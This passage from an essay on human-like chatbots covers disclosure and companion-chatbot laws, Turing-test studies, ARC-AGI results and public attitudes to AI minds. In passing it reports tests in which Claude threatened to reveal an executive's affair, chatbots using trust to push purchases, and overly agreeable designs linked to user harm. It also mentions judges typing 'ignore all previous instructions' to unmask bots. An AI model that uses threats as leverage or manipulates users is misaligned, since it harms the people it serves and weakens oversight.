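He says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious, but this is in tension with his view that consciousness is inaccessible from outside and that claims about it will be very hard to rebut. If so, a chatbot trained to deny having feelings may still have them, and its denial is no better evidence than LaMDA's claim to be a person. He also dismisses academic work on the welfare of AI systems as premature and dangerous, though it is hard to see how else anyone would find out whether he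 is right. His advice makes more sense as a way to protect users from a sales technique, since that doesn't require knowing what the machine feels.

It is also hard to decide which signs to remove. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, examined 2,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection, along with answers that several older OpenAI models gave to 100 specially written prompts. They also used indirect questions and role-play, because direct questions about feelings often produced a disclaimer. They found 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, but their examples include "I apologize for the confusion" and even some sentences that begin "As an AI language model, I". By that standard, a chatbot's answer can count as human-like even when it says it comes from an AI, so a law would need a narrower target, such as claims to suffer.

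### Persuasion without a person

Peter, Riemer and West argue in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025) that recent chatbots often write more persuasively and empathetically than people do, without any real empathy. Science fiction led us to expect brilliant but cold machines. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), their summary for general readers, they say that we got "super communicators" instead, and that it is therefore pointless to tell people not to see chatbots as human-like.

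Peter and colleagues worry most about trust combined with persuasion. For example, a user could tell a companion chatbot about her insomnia and money troubles, and weeks later it could casually recommend a brand of mattress. She might ignore the same recommendation in an advertisement. The researchers think that telling users they are talking to an AI is necessary but won't be enough, because these systems are so seductive. They propose a test of how human-like a system is, since existing tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. Companies would have to publish the score, and lawmakers could then set limits for different ages and uses, much as films have age ratings.

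The evidence on persuasion is less uniform than this suggests. According to *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, a model's effectiveness "cannot be taken for granted" and depends on the setting, with conversations over several turns perhaps working better than single messages. The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) cites a secret experiment on Reddit in which bots were supposedly up to six times as persuasive as people, but calls it controversial. Newer models may well be more persuasive than the ones in these studies. To sell the mattress, though, the chatbot only has to be fairly good, cheap and available to millions of people at once, at any hour, even if it is no better than a human salesman.

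Human-like chatbots also do some good. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of 58 sources, found its strongest evidence in studies of therapeutic chatbots, which reduced symptoms in the short term in some settings. It found only limited evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for long. *Tool or Companion?* describes reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm among users, and attributes these harms to designs that suggest warmth and agree too readily. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, say that the effects of human-like AI are often benign. These benefits and harms are a reason to regulate particular features and uses, and to oppose Dennett's outright ban if it would also cover openly artificial companions.

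### Disclosure and companion chatbot laws

The European Union's AI Act includes the simplest of these proposals. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A grace period until 2 December covers only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market.

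The exception for obvious cases probably matters more for ChatGPT, which most users know is an AI, than for a customer-service agent called Anna. The Commission wants companies to interpret the exception narrowly. Even so, a notice can only correct a false belief about who is typing, and Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program.

California goes further, because its lawmakers were concerned with attachment as well as deception. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the first US law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the main disclosure rule, operators must say clearly that a chatbot isn't human if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that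 the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

On the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought this might amount to a ban on children using conversational bots. He promised to work on a replacement, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported SB 1119.

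National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the new law requires operators to establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's account must stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, send no push notifications, and keep no lasting memory of conversations, though some exceptions to the memory rule apply from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that operators must undergo independent safety audits, and that a companion bill imposes a four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16.

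The default settings seem more useful than another reminder. They limit the time a child spends with the chatbot and remove the memory that helps it seem like a friend. Memory is also one of the main ingredients on Suleyman's list. Deciding which products the law covers is hard. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, and exempts certain customer-service, research and technical tools. Raine, for example, used ChatGPT, which other teenagers use for homework.

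China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to warn users against excessive use and to step in when users showed signs of addiction, so the concern is much the same as California's. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like custom agents as the date approached.

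These laws do very little about the dangers that Good and Russell described. The European Commission says that the duty to inform people doesn't cover systems that work in the background or communicate only with other machines. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a server without writing to any person. The EU addresses that kind of risk in separate rules on general-purpose models.

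## Does conversing like a person track general ability?

A law that makes chatbots identify themselves is useful only if people can't otherwise tell they're talking to one. Experiments show how often people can't tell, and the results also bear on whether human-like conversation requires general intelligence. If it does, as Turing's followers think, systems that converse better should also be better at most other things. Bender's followers think fluency is misleading, in which case a system could talk like a person and still fail at problems that most people can solve.

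### Turing's game with modern chatbots

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) set up the game much as Turing described it. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people paid to take part online. They played 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. Jones and Bergen had released these results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

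The machines were ELIZA and three LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Every LLM received basic instructions saying that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, along with the rules and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

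| System | Character to play? | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who guessed would pick the machine about half the time. GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the character, and in 19 out of 20 experiments of that size, guessing would give a share within this range:

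0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 254) ≈ 0.44 to 0.56

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it played a character, far more often than guessing would give and more often than they picked the real person. Without the character, its share was 36 per cent, well below the guessing level, so judges could often tell which was the human.

GPT-4.5 could seem more human than a real person because the judges were comparing each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, and plenty of real people don't fit that idea. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

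### What the character changed

The character doubled GPT-4.5's share but added nothing to its knowledge of mathematics, law or programming. Both versions had the same weights, so the difference came from how the model conversed.

The lowest scores in the table are even harder to reconcile with the idea that human-like talk tracks ability. Judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o could write working computer programs and ELIZA could do little more than turn "my" into "your". Some judges who thought ELIZA was human said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

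Jones and Bergen rightly argue that GPT-4.5's dependence on the character doesn't invalidate its pass. Every program needs instructions, and developers could train the model to behave the same way without a prompt. Staying in character with a suspicious stranger also takes skill, and ELIZA couldn't have followed such an instruction. But we can infer general ability from a pass only if passes become more common as ability rises, and here the pass rate changed by 37 points while ability stayed the same.

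One could object that the basic version had a goal but failed because it wasn't intelligent enough to work out how to reach it. Bergen came close to this argument in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models could appear human-like but had "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

These results don't refute Turing, because hardly any of the judges gave the machines the kind of oral examination he described. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or typed "ignore all previous instructions". They were also unusually accurate when they picked a partner as human because it didn't know something. Turing had expected a machine to make a few deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, but he thought the hard part would be getting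 things right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how human-like a system is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

### Longer games, another language and a detector

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran the game again with a fixed 15 minutes and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers gave the same character to GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 over the person in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but was picked less often. The longer game may be the reason, since the researchers changed both the model and the time limit.

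Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. When they ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, only 16 of 37 judges were right. Turing's standard was that a machine should fool judges as often as the man does, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it.

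Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain why other researchers' chatbots passed. Their data don't support this very well, because the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right. The instructions they gave GPT-4-Turbo seem a likelier cause of the difference. They told it to be a student who writes in formal language, makes frequent grammatical errors and leaves out punctuation, which is a strange way for a student to chat.

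In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that their Finnish participants received and asked it to write a prompt that would help an LLM play well. They had predicted that the model would fail, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

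This partly answers Bergen's point about GPT-4.5, because a newer model did work out what it would take to pass when someone asked. But the sample was only 36 games. A machine "passes" here if the researchers can't show that judges beat chance, and with so few games they could easily miss judges who are right 60 per cent of the time. The judges also relied heavily on slang, typing errors and missing commas, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

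The chatbots' writing still differs from people's in ways that human judges often miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games through GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from statistical patterns in the words. GPTZero identified the human in 89 per cent of pairs, against 55 per cent for the original judges. It managed only 59 per cent on ELIZA, so it detects text from LLMs rather than from machines in general. Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, often mistook the machine for the human when the machine had a character to play, as people did. It identified the human 59 per cent of the time in those pairs, compared with 96 per cent when the machine had no character.

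### Puzzles without words

To find out whether fluent systems have other abilities, we need a test in which talking well doesn't help. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed one called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs a task it has practised.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, harder version. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to produce the second. In one puzzle, coloured shapes lie around a rectangular frame with holes in it. The test-taker has to work out from the examples that the answer keeps only the framed area, with each shape resized and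 placed in its matching hole.

Vocabulary and knowledge of history don't help with the puzzles, and the designers tried to make each one unlike the others so that memorising old ones wouldn't help either. They tested the puzzles on about 400 members of the public. The final set includes only puzzles that at least two people solved. People got about two-thirds of their attempted answers right, usually in two or three minutes.

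GPT-4.5 scored 0 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark when it was released in March 2025, according to The Decoder. The same month, Jones and Bergen reported that judges thought GPT-4.5 was human more often than they thought actual humans were.

This is the clearest evidence that the sceptics about fluency were right, but it has limits. Models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, which puts them at a disadvantage to people, who see coloured shapes. GPT-4.5 was also good at many things besides conversation, so its score of zero shows only that it couldn't handle one kind of unfamiliar problem.

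Scores on the original puzzles show a similar pattern over a longer period. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Yet in those four years chatbots went from rambling to holding a good conversation, and developers scaled up the underlying models more than 10,000-fold, by Chollet and colleagues' estimate.

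Then, in late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Because o3 writes out its working before it answers, it can try an idea and drop it. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder to solve by the method of trying huge numbers of possible rules. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored only 3 per cent on it, and they treat anything under 5 per cent as noise. By the end of 2025, the winning team in the ARC Prize 2025 contest had reached 24 per cent under the contest's limits on computing.

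Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the version with interactive environments, followed the same pattern but rose faster. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, recalls that every leading system scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in a run that cost about $26,000.

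Hardly any of this improvement could have shown up in a five-minute chat, because judges in such chats already picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. Someone who judged AI by its conversation would have overestimated it in early 2025 and might have noticed little change since.

Astra's scores depend on the set-up, as GPT-4.5's did in the Turing test. Preserving Astra's reasoning between requests added 37 points, coincidentally the same gain that GPT-4.5 got from its character. Anyone who dismisses the Turing test result because it depended on the right prompt should be equally careful about attributing Astra's near-perfect score to the model alone. But the preserved reasoning let Astra build on its own earlier work, whereas the character was an instruction about how GPT-4.5 should come across.

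Sounding human was still one of AI systems' weaknesses in 2026, at least in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified about 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. These were not the year's strongest systems, so the weakness may not last.

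### Four combinations

Fluency and ability can be combined in four ways, and there is a machine for each.

| | Solves hard problems outside conversation | Doesn't solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Converses fluently | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4.5, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| Doesn't converse fluently | AlphaGo, AlphaFold | ELIZA |

A machine can be very capable without seeming to have a mind. AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes proteins fold into, but neither program can hold a conversation. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and neural networks, lists games and protein folding among the areas where machines reached human performance.

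But AlphaGo can't play chess or predict how a protein folds. Both programs are specialists, and nobody has built a machine with general ability but no fluent language to take their place in the table. People with global aphasia who can still reason come closest, so the combination is possible for a human brain.

Turing's followers can still reasonably argue that fluency could be close to necessary for a generally able machine, even though it clearly isn't sufficient. Every machine with a serious claim to general ability also converses well, perhaps because it learned so much from text. But the pattern may also just reflect what companies sell. A firm that wants hundreds of millions of customers will make its most capable system talk, whether or not talking helped it become capable.

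### How earlier predictions did

In 1950 Turing forecast that machines would do well in a five-minute game in about fifty years, which was too optimistic by roughly a quarter of a century. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used a simpler game in which the judge talks to only one partner, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time. Temtsin and colleagues quote Turing as saying in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test. That looks too pessimistic, unless one shares their view that no machine has properly passed yet.

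The original ARC puzzles are evidence against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already general. A year later, GPT-4o could attempt the puzzles but failed 95 per cent of them, though people typically need only about 30 seconds to solve each one. This supports Morris and colleagues' objection to counting breadth alone.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail a Turing test. Their prediction has not held for chatbots in general, though it is now hard to check for systems trained only on text.

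When ARC Prize (2025) announced its new puzzles in March 2025, it said that AGI "still needs new ideas". It had good grounds for this, because years of making language models bigger had barely raised the scores. The later gains came largely from letting models work through a problem at length, which is arguably a new idea. But this method was added to language models and did not replace them, so the zero scores did not mean that this whole line of research was stuck.

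LeCun's claim in February 2026 that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions held up less well. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to require this ability, since a player has to work out from observation how an environment will respond and then plan a route to a goal. By September, Astra had done this in most of the environments, which is evidence against LeCun's claim if Astra counts as an LLM. But the environments are small simulated worlds, so a high score doesn't show that Astra could guide a robot around a kitchen.

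In 2023, fluency was a good reason to test what else a system could do. People could infer from it that they weren't dealing with another ELIZA, but not how capable the system was in other ways. The tests that followed showed that the fluent systems of the time were much weaker at unfamiliar problems than they sounded, and that their successors would not necessarily share this weakness.

### What would settle the rest

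Nobody has yet measured how closely human-like conversation tracks general ability when every model plays the same character. Jones and Bergen's results suggest there may be some connection, since GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than Llama when both played the same young introvert. But Llama came out slightly ahead without the character, and two models are far too few to establish a pattern. A better experiment would give twenty or thirty models of widely differing ability the same few characters, and compare how often each passes for human with how well it solves problems it hasn't seen before. Conversation would be a useful rough guide to ability if the better problem-solvers passed more often whatever the character, but not if the choice of character explained nearly all the differences.

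The other open question is how general the new ability is. On both of the later ARC tests, systems started close to zero and improved after the test became public. The improvement may have come from more capable models or from training on similar puzzles. Keeping the questions hidden doesn't fully prevent developers from tailoring systems to a test. Chollet and colleagues estimate that teams received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles of the first version, and each score revealed a little about what worked.

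A stronger test would use long jobs in fields that no developer had prepared for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already measures ability by the length of task an agent can complete, using the time a skilled person needs as the yardstick. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person would take, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h were one hour and b were 1 (both invented values), the agent would complete about 86 per cent of ten-minute tasks and 11 per cent of eight-hour ones. Bluffing is harder in a long task than in a chat, because an early mistake can ruin the result hours later, whereas a judge may never notice a wrong answer about the weather.

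To test whether a model's ability is general, someone could write a set of such tasks after its release, in trades as different as surveying and bookkeeping, and run the model on them once in a standard set-up. If its time horizon in those trades was about as long as in programming, where developers train their models hardest, it would be difficult to deny that its ability was general. If its horizon was hours in programming and minutes everywhere else, then however well it conversed, the sceptics would still be largely right.

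## Does human-like talk make people expect and fear AGI?

Most judges who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person were making a quick guess in a game. For that impression to lead to fear of AGI, people would have to believe the machine has a mind, conclude that general intelligence exists or is near, and find this alarming. Psychologists and pollsters have studied these steps, but usually one at a time and mostly among Americans. They know a fair amount about when people see minds in machines but much less about whether this leads anyone to expect AGI.

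### Why people see minds in machines

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism with three factors. One factor is our knowledge of people. We know more about being a person than about being anything else, so when something behaves a bit like a person, that knowledge comes to mind first. We can correct the impression afterwards, but only if we have another explanation and make the effort to use it.

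The other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict what happens around them, and assuming that a thing has intentions is often the quickest way to do so. Waytz and colleagues later found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. People also want company, and Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people attributed more human-like qualities to gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner.

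A chatbot engages all three factors, since it calls itself "I", gives answers that are hard to predict and is available to talk at any hour. The theory suggests that a lonely user who doesn't know how an LLM works will see more of a mind in it than a busy programmer will. It doesn't imply that either user will fear the chatbot. Many dog owners, for example, believe that their dog feels guilt but aren't afraid of it.

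Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, showed that people also apply social rules to computers without believing that the computers have minds. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used another computer or paper. When asked, the participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon called the behaviour mindless, meaning that it came from habit and not from a belief about the machine.

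Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect with a desktop computer, perhaps because desktop computers had become so ordinary. Politeness toward chatbots may fade for the same reason. In any case, we can infer very little about what people think ChatGPT is from the fact that they type "please" to it.

### How many people think AI has a mind?

Survey results on whether chatbots have experiences depend heavily on the question asked. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents to what extent ChatGPT was capable of having experiences, on a scale from clearly not to clearly so. About two-thirds chose a point above the bottom of the scale. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more experience to it.

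The nonprofit Sentience Institute started the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. The institute asks more bluntly whether any existing robot or AI is sentient, which it defines as having the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In 2023, 18.8 per cent of US adults said yes and 39 per cent were not sure. This is compatible with Colombatto and Fleming's result, because someone who put ChatGPT at 5 on a 100-point scale would be among their two-thirds but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS. It would therefore be wrong to report that most people think ChatGPT is conscious.

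The AIMS share has hardly moved. It was 18 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to the Sentience Institute, and 17 per cent in late 2024, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). With a margin of error of about three points, these are the same number. Chatbots went from a curiosity to a household product in that time, so the figures are fairly good evidence that fluent talk has not persuaded large numbers of people that machines can feel. (Some people may have been won over while others changed their minds the other way, which the totals wouldn't show.)

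Most people who think a sentient AI exists don't seem to have ChatGPT in mind, either. In the Sentience Institute's figures for 2023, 10 per cent of adults thought that ChatGPT was sentient, about half as many as thought that some AI was. Among adults up to 35, 25.6 per cent said that a sentient AI existed, compared with 10.7 per cent of those aged 55 or over.

AIMS also includes ratings of particular mental abilities, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). These ratings did rise after 2021, but only by a few points.

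| Ability | All AIs, 2021 | All AIs, 2023 | LLMs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

People rated AIs much higher for thinking than for feeling, which fits the split between agency and experience that psychologists find elsewhere. They rated LLMs lower than AIs in general on all four abilities. If human-like talk were the main reason people see a mind in AI, LLMs should have been rated highest, because they talk best.

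However, the survey's definitions probably explain some of this. Respondents read that robots and AIs are "intelligent entities built by humans", which may exist now or in the future and include virtual copies of human brains. They read that LLMs are algorithms that can recognise, summarise and generate text. People would expect more feeling from a copied brain than from a text algorithm. The LLM ratings also came from a separate survey with more questions about risk. So the comparison reflects how people rate the idea of an LLM, and someone who has just spent an hour talking to one might rate it differently.

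### Who answers the questions

Many researchers in this field recruit participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues asked the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults from panels chosen to match the US population and 1,510 adults from Prolific's "representative sample". The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions.

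In the Prolific group, 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the national sample. Yet the Prolific group were less likely to think that a sentient AI existed (11 per cent compared with 17 per cent), rated the minds of AIs lower and saw AIs as less threatening.

Participants who read and watched more about AI tended to attribute more mind to it, as did Colombatto and Fleming's frequent users. The data therefore don't support the idea that talking to chatbots makes people less likely to see minds in them. Given this pattern, the Prolific group should have scored higher than the national sample, but it scored lower. Age, income, politics and experience of AI together did not explain the gap, so researchers can't simply adjust Prolific results to make them representative. The levels of belief found in a Prolific study call for some caution, even when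 its participants match the census on age and sex.

### "AI is like a teacher"

People may not report an impression they are barely aware of. To get around this, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___". It collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, from a new group of about 1,000 people in each of twelve months.

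To score how human-like each metaphor was, they used a language model that fills in missing words. They replaced "AI" with a blank and compared the probability of a human pronoun with that of "it":

score = log [P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it")]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in "___ is a teacher" the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" a probability of 0.02. The score is log(0.06/0.02), or about 1.1, and any score above zero counts as human-like. For "___ is a library", the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.30, which gives a score of about −5.7.

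Over the period, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34 per cent and their warmth by 41 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 10 metaphors in 100 had been human-like at the start, about 13 would have been at the end. Most of the change that Cheng and colleagues describe came after ChatGPT was already famous, which makes it harder to attribute to the first shock of the technology.

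But someone who calls AI a teacher may only mean that it explains things, not that it has a mind. Older people used more human-like metaphors, while younger people were more likely to say that a sentient AI existed, which suggests that the metaphors and the AIMS question measure different things. The participants also came from Prolific. They resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the AIMS comparison shows that this isn't always enough to make a sample's views representative.

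People who described AI with warmer, more human-like metaphors tended to trust it more and be readier to use it, which is the more important result for whether human-like talk leads to fear. Among the common metaphors, "thief" was most clearly associated with distrust. People who call AI a thief are probably thinking of things it takes, such as jobs or artists' work, rather than a mind with plans for humanity.

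### From a mind to AGI

In mid-2023, a supplement to AIMS included questions about when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. Among respondents who didn't say "never", the median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

By most definitions, AGI is either the same as human-level AI or harder to achieve, yet respondents expected it three years earlier. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain that they deliberately left all three terms undefined to find out how people responded to the words themselves. The responses suggest that many people don't attach the experts' meaning to "AGI".

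The word "general" may sound less impressive to people than "human-level" or "super". A survey in which people expect AGI in two years is therefore poor evidence that they expect a machine that can do nearly everything a person can.

The five-year median for human-level AI is short and easier to interpret, but it doesn't show where the expectation came from. Respondents could have got it from talking to a chatbot, from news about exam results, or from company executives who predicted the same thing. The medians also don't show whether the people who saw a mind in LLMs were the ones who expected AGI soon, so the link between the two beliefs remains largely untested.

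Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked American adults in 2021 and again in 2023 whether they agreed with statements about AGI. People were more willing to agree that AGI could be built than that it should be. Most disagreed that an AGI should have the same rights as a human being, and they disagreed more strongly in 2023, after two years in which chatbots had become more human-like.

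### Does seeing a mind frighten people?

In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more mind to LLMs tended to see less existential risk from AI and to feel less threatened by it. They also trusted AI more and cared more about how people treat it. If people fear AI because they see a mind in it, we would expect those who see more of a mind to be more afraid.

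This is only a correlation, and the way the researchers measured mind may have produced some of it. Their index is the average of 14 ratings. Several concern pleasant qualities, such as being friendly with humans and keeping to goals that are safe for them, while only three concern seeking power, having motivations of its own and choosing its own goals. Take two invented respondents. One thinks LLMs are rational and friendly but have no desires or feelings, and gives 80 to nine items and 20 to the other five. The other thinks LLMs want power, and gives 90 to the three items about self-direction and 30 to the other eleven:

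friendly helper: (9 × 80 + 5 × 20) ÷ 14 ≈ 59

power-seeker: (3 × 90 + 11 × 30) ÷ 14 ≈ 43

The second respondent has more reason to be frightened but gets the lower score for "mind". The researchers' statistical analysis separated the ratings into three groups, one of them self-direction. Comparing fear with the self-direction ratings alone would be a much better test of whether people fear a machine with a will of its own.

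In the main AIMS surveys, the share of respondents who agreed that AIs may harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and the share who thought AIs may harm future generations rose from 69.2 to 74.7 per cent. But belief that a sentient AI existed did not change. Respondents did rate AIs somewhat higher on analytical thinking, so their growing worry may have been a reaction to what the systems could do.

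Some of the worry is about AI companies, and people can distrust a company without thinking its product has a mind. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that only 23 per cent of US adults trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits.

The evidence on whether science fiction makes people fear AI is also mixed. People who thought that reality was coming to resemble science fiction saw slightly more risk from AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it. The links with trust and positive feelings were stronger than the link with risk.

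### Changing the words

Surveys can't show what would happen if people encountered less human-like language, so Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They used Prolific to recruit Americans without a computer science background and analysed the responses of 815 who passed a reading test.

Most participants read three neutral articles, either about LLMs or about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on Netflix or Amazon. The researchers wrote a human-like and a plain version of each article. For example, where one LLM article stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", its plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including reports of Hinton's departure from Google and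 of tests in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The effect of the wording is the difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

If agreement with a statement rose by 0.3 points among readers of the human-like version and by 0.2 points among readers of the plain version, the effect of the wording would be 0.1 points. Subtracting one from the other removes any effect that reading about AI has regardless of style.

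Hou and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can give evidence that an effect exists, but a failed test may mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find it. A Bayes factor separates these cases by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

BF₁₀ = P(results | some effect) ÷ P(results | no effect)

BF₀₁ is the same fraction upside down. By a common convention, a value above 3 favours the hypothesis on top, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. If someone initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely, a BF₀₁ of 4.83 would raise her probability of "no effect" from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent (4.83 ÷ 5.83). The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, so Hou and colleagues also tried narrower and wider ranges of expected effects, and their conclusions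 mostly held.

The table gives the results for four of the thirteen outcomes.

| Outcome | Danger articles, before and after | Human-like or plain wording, LLM articles | Human-like or plain wording, both technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | Changed | No effect | No effect |
| Confidence in safety testing | Changed | No effect | No effect |
| AI replacing workers | Little or no change | No effect | No effect |
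| People losing control of AI | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | No effect |

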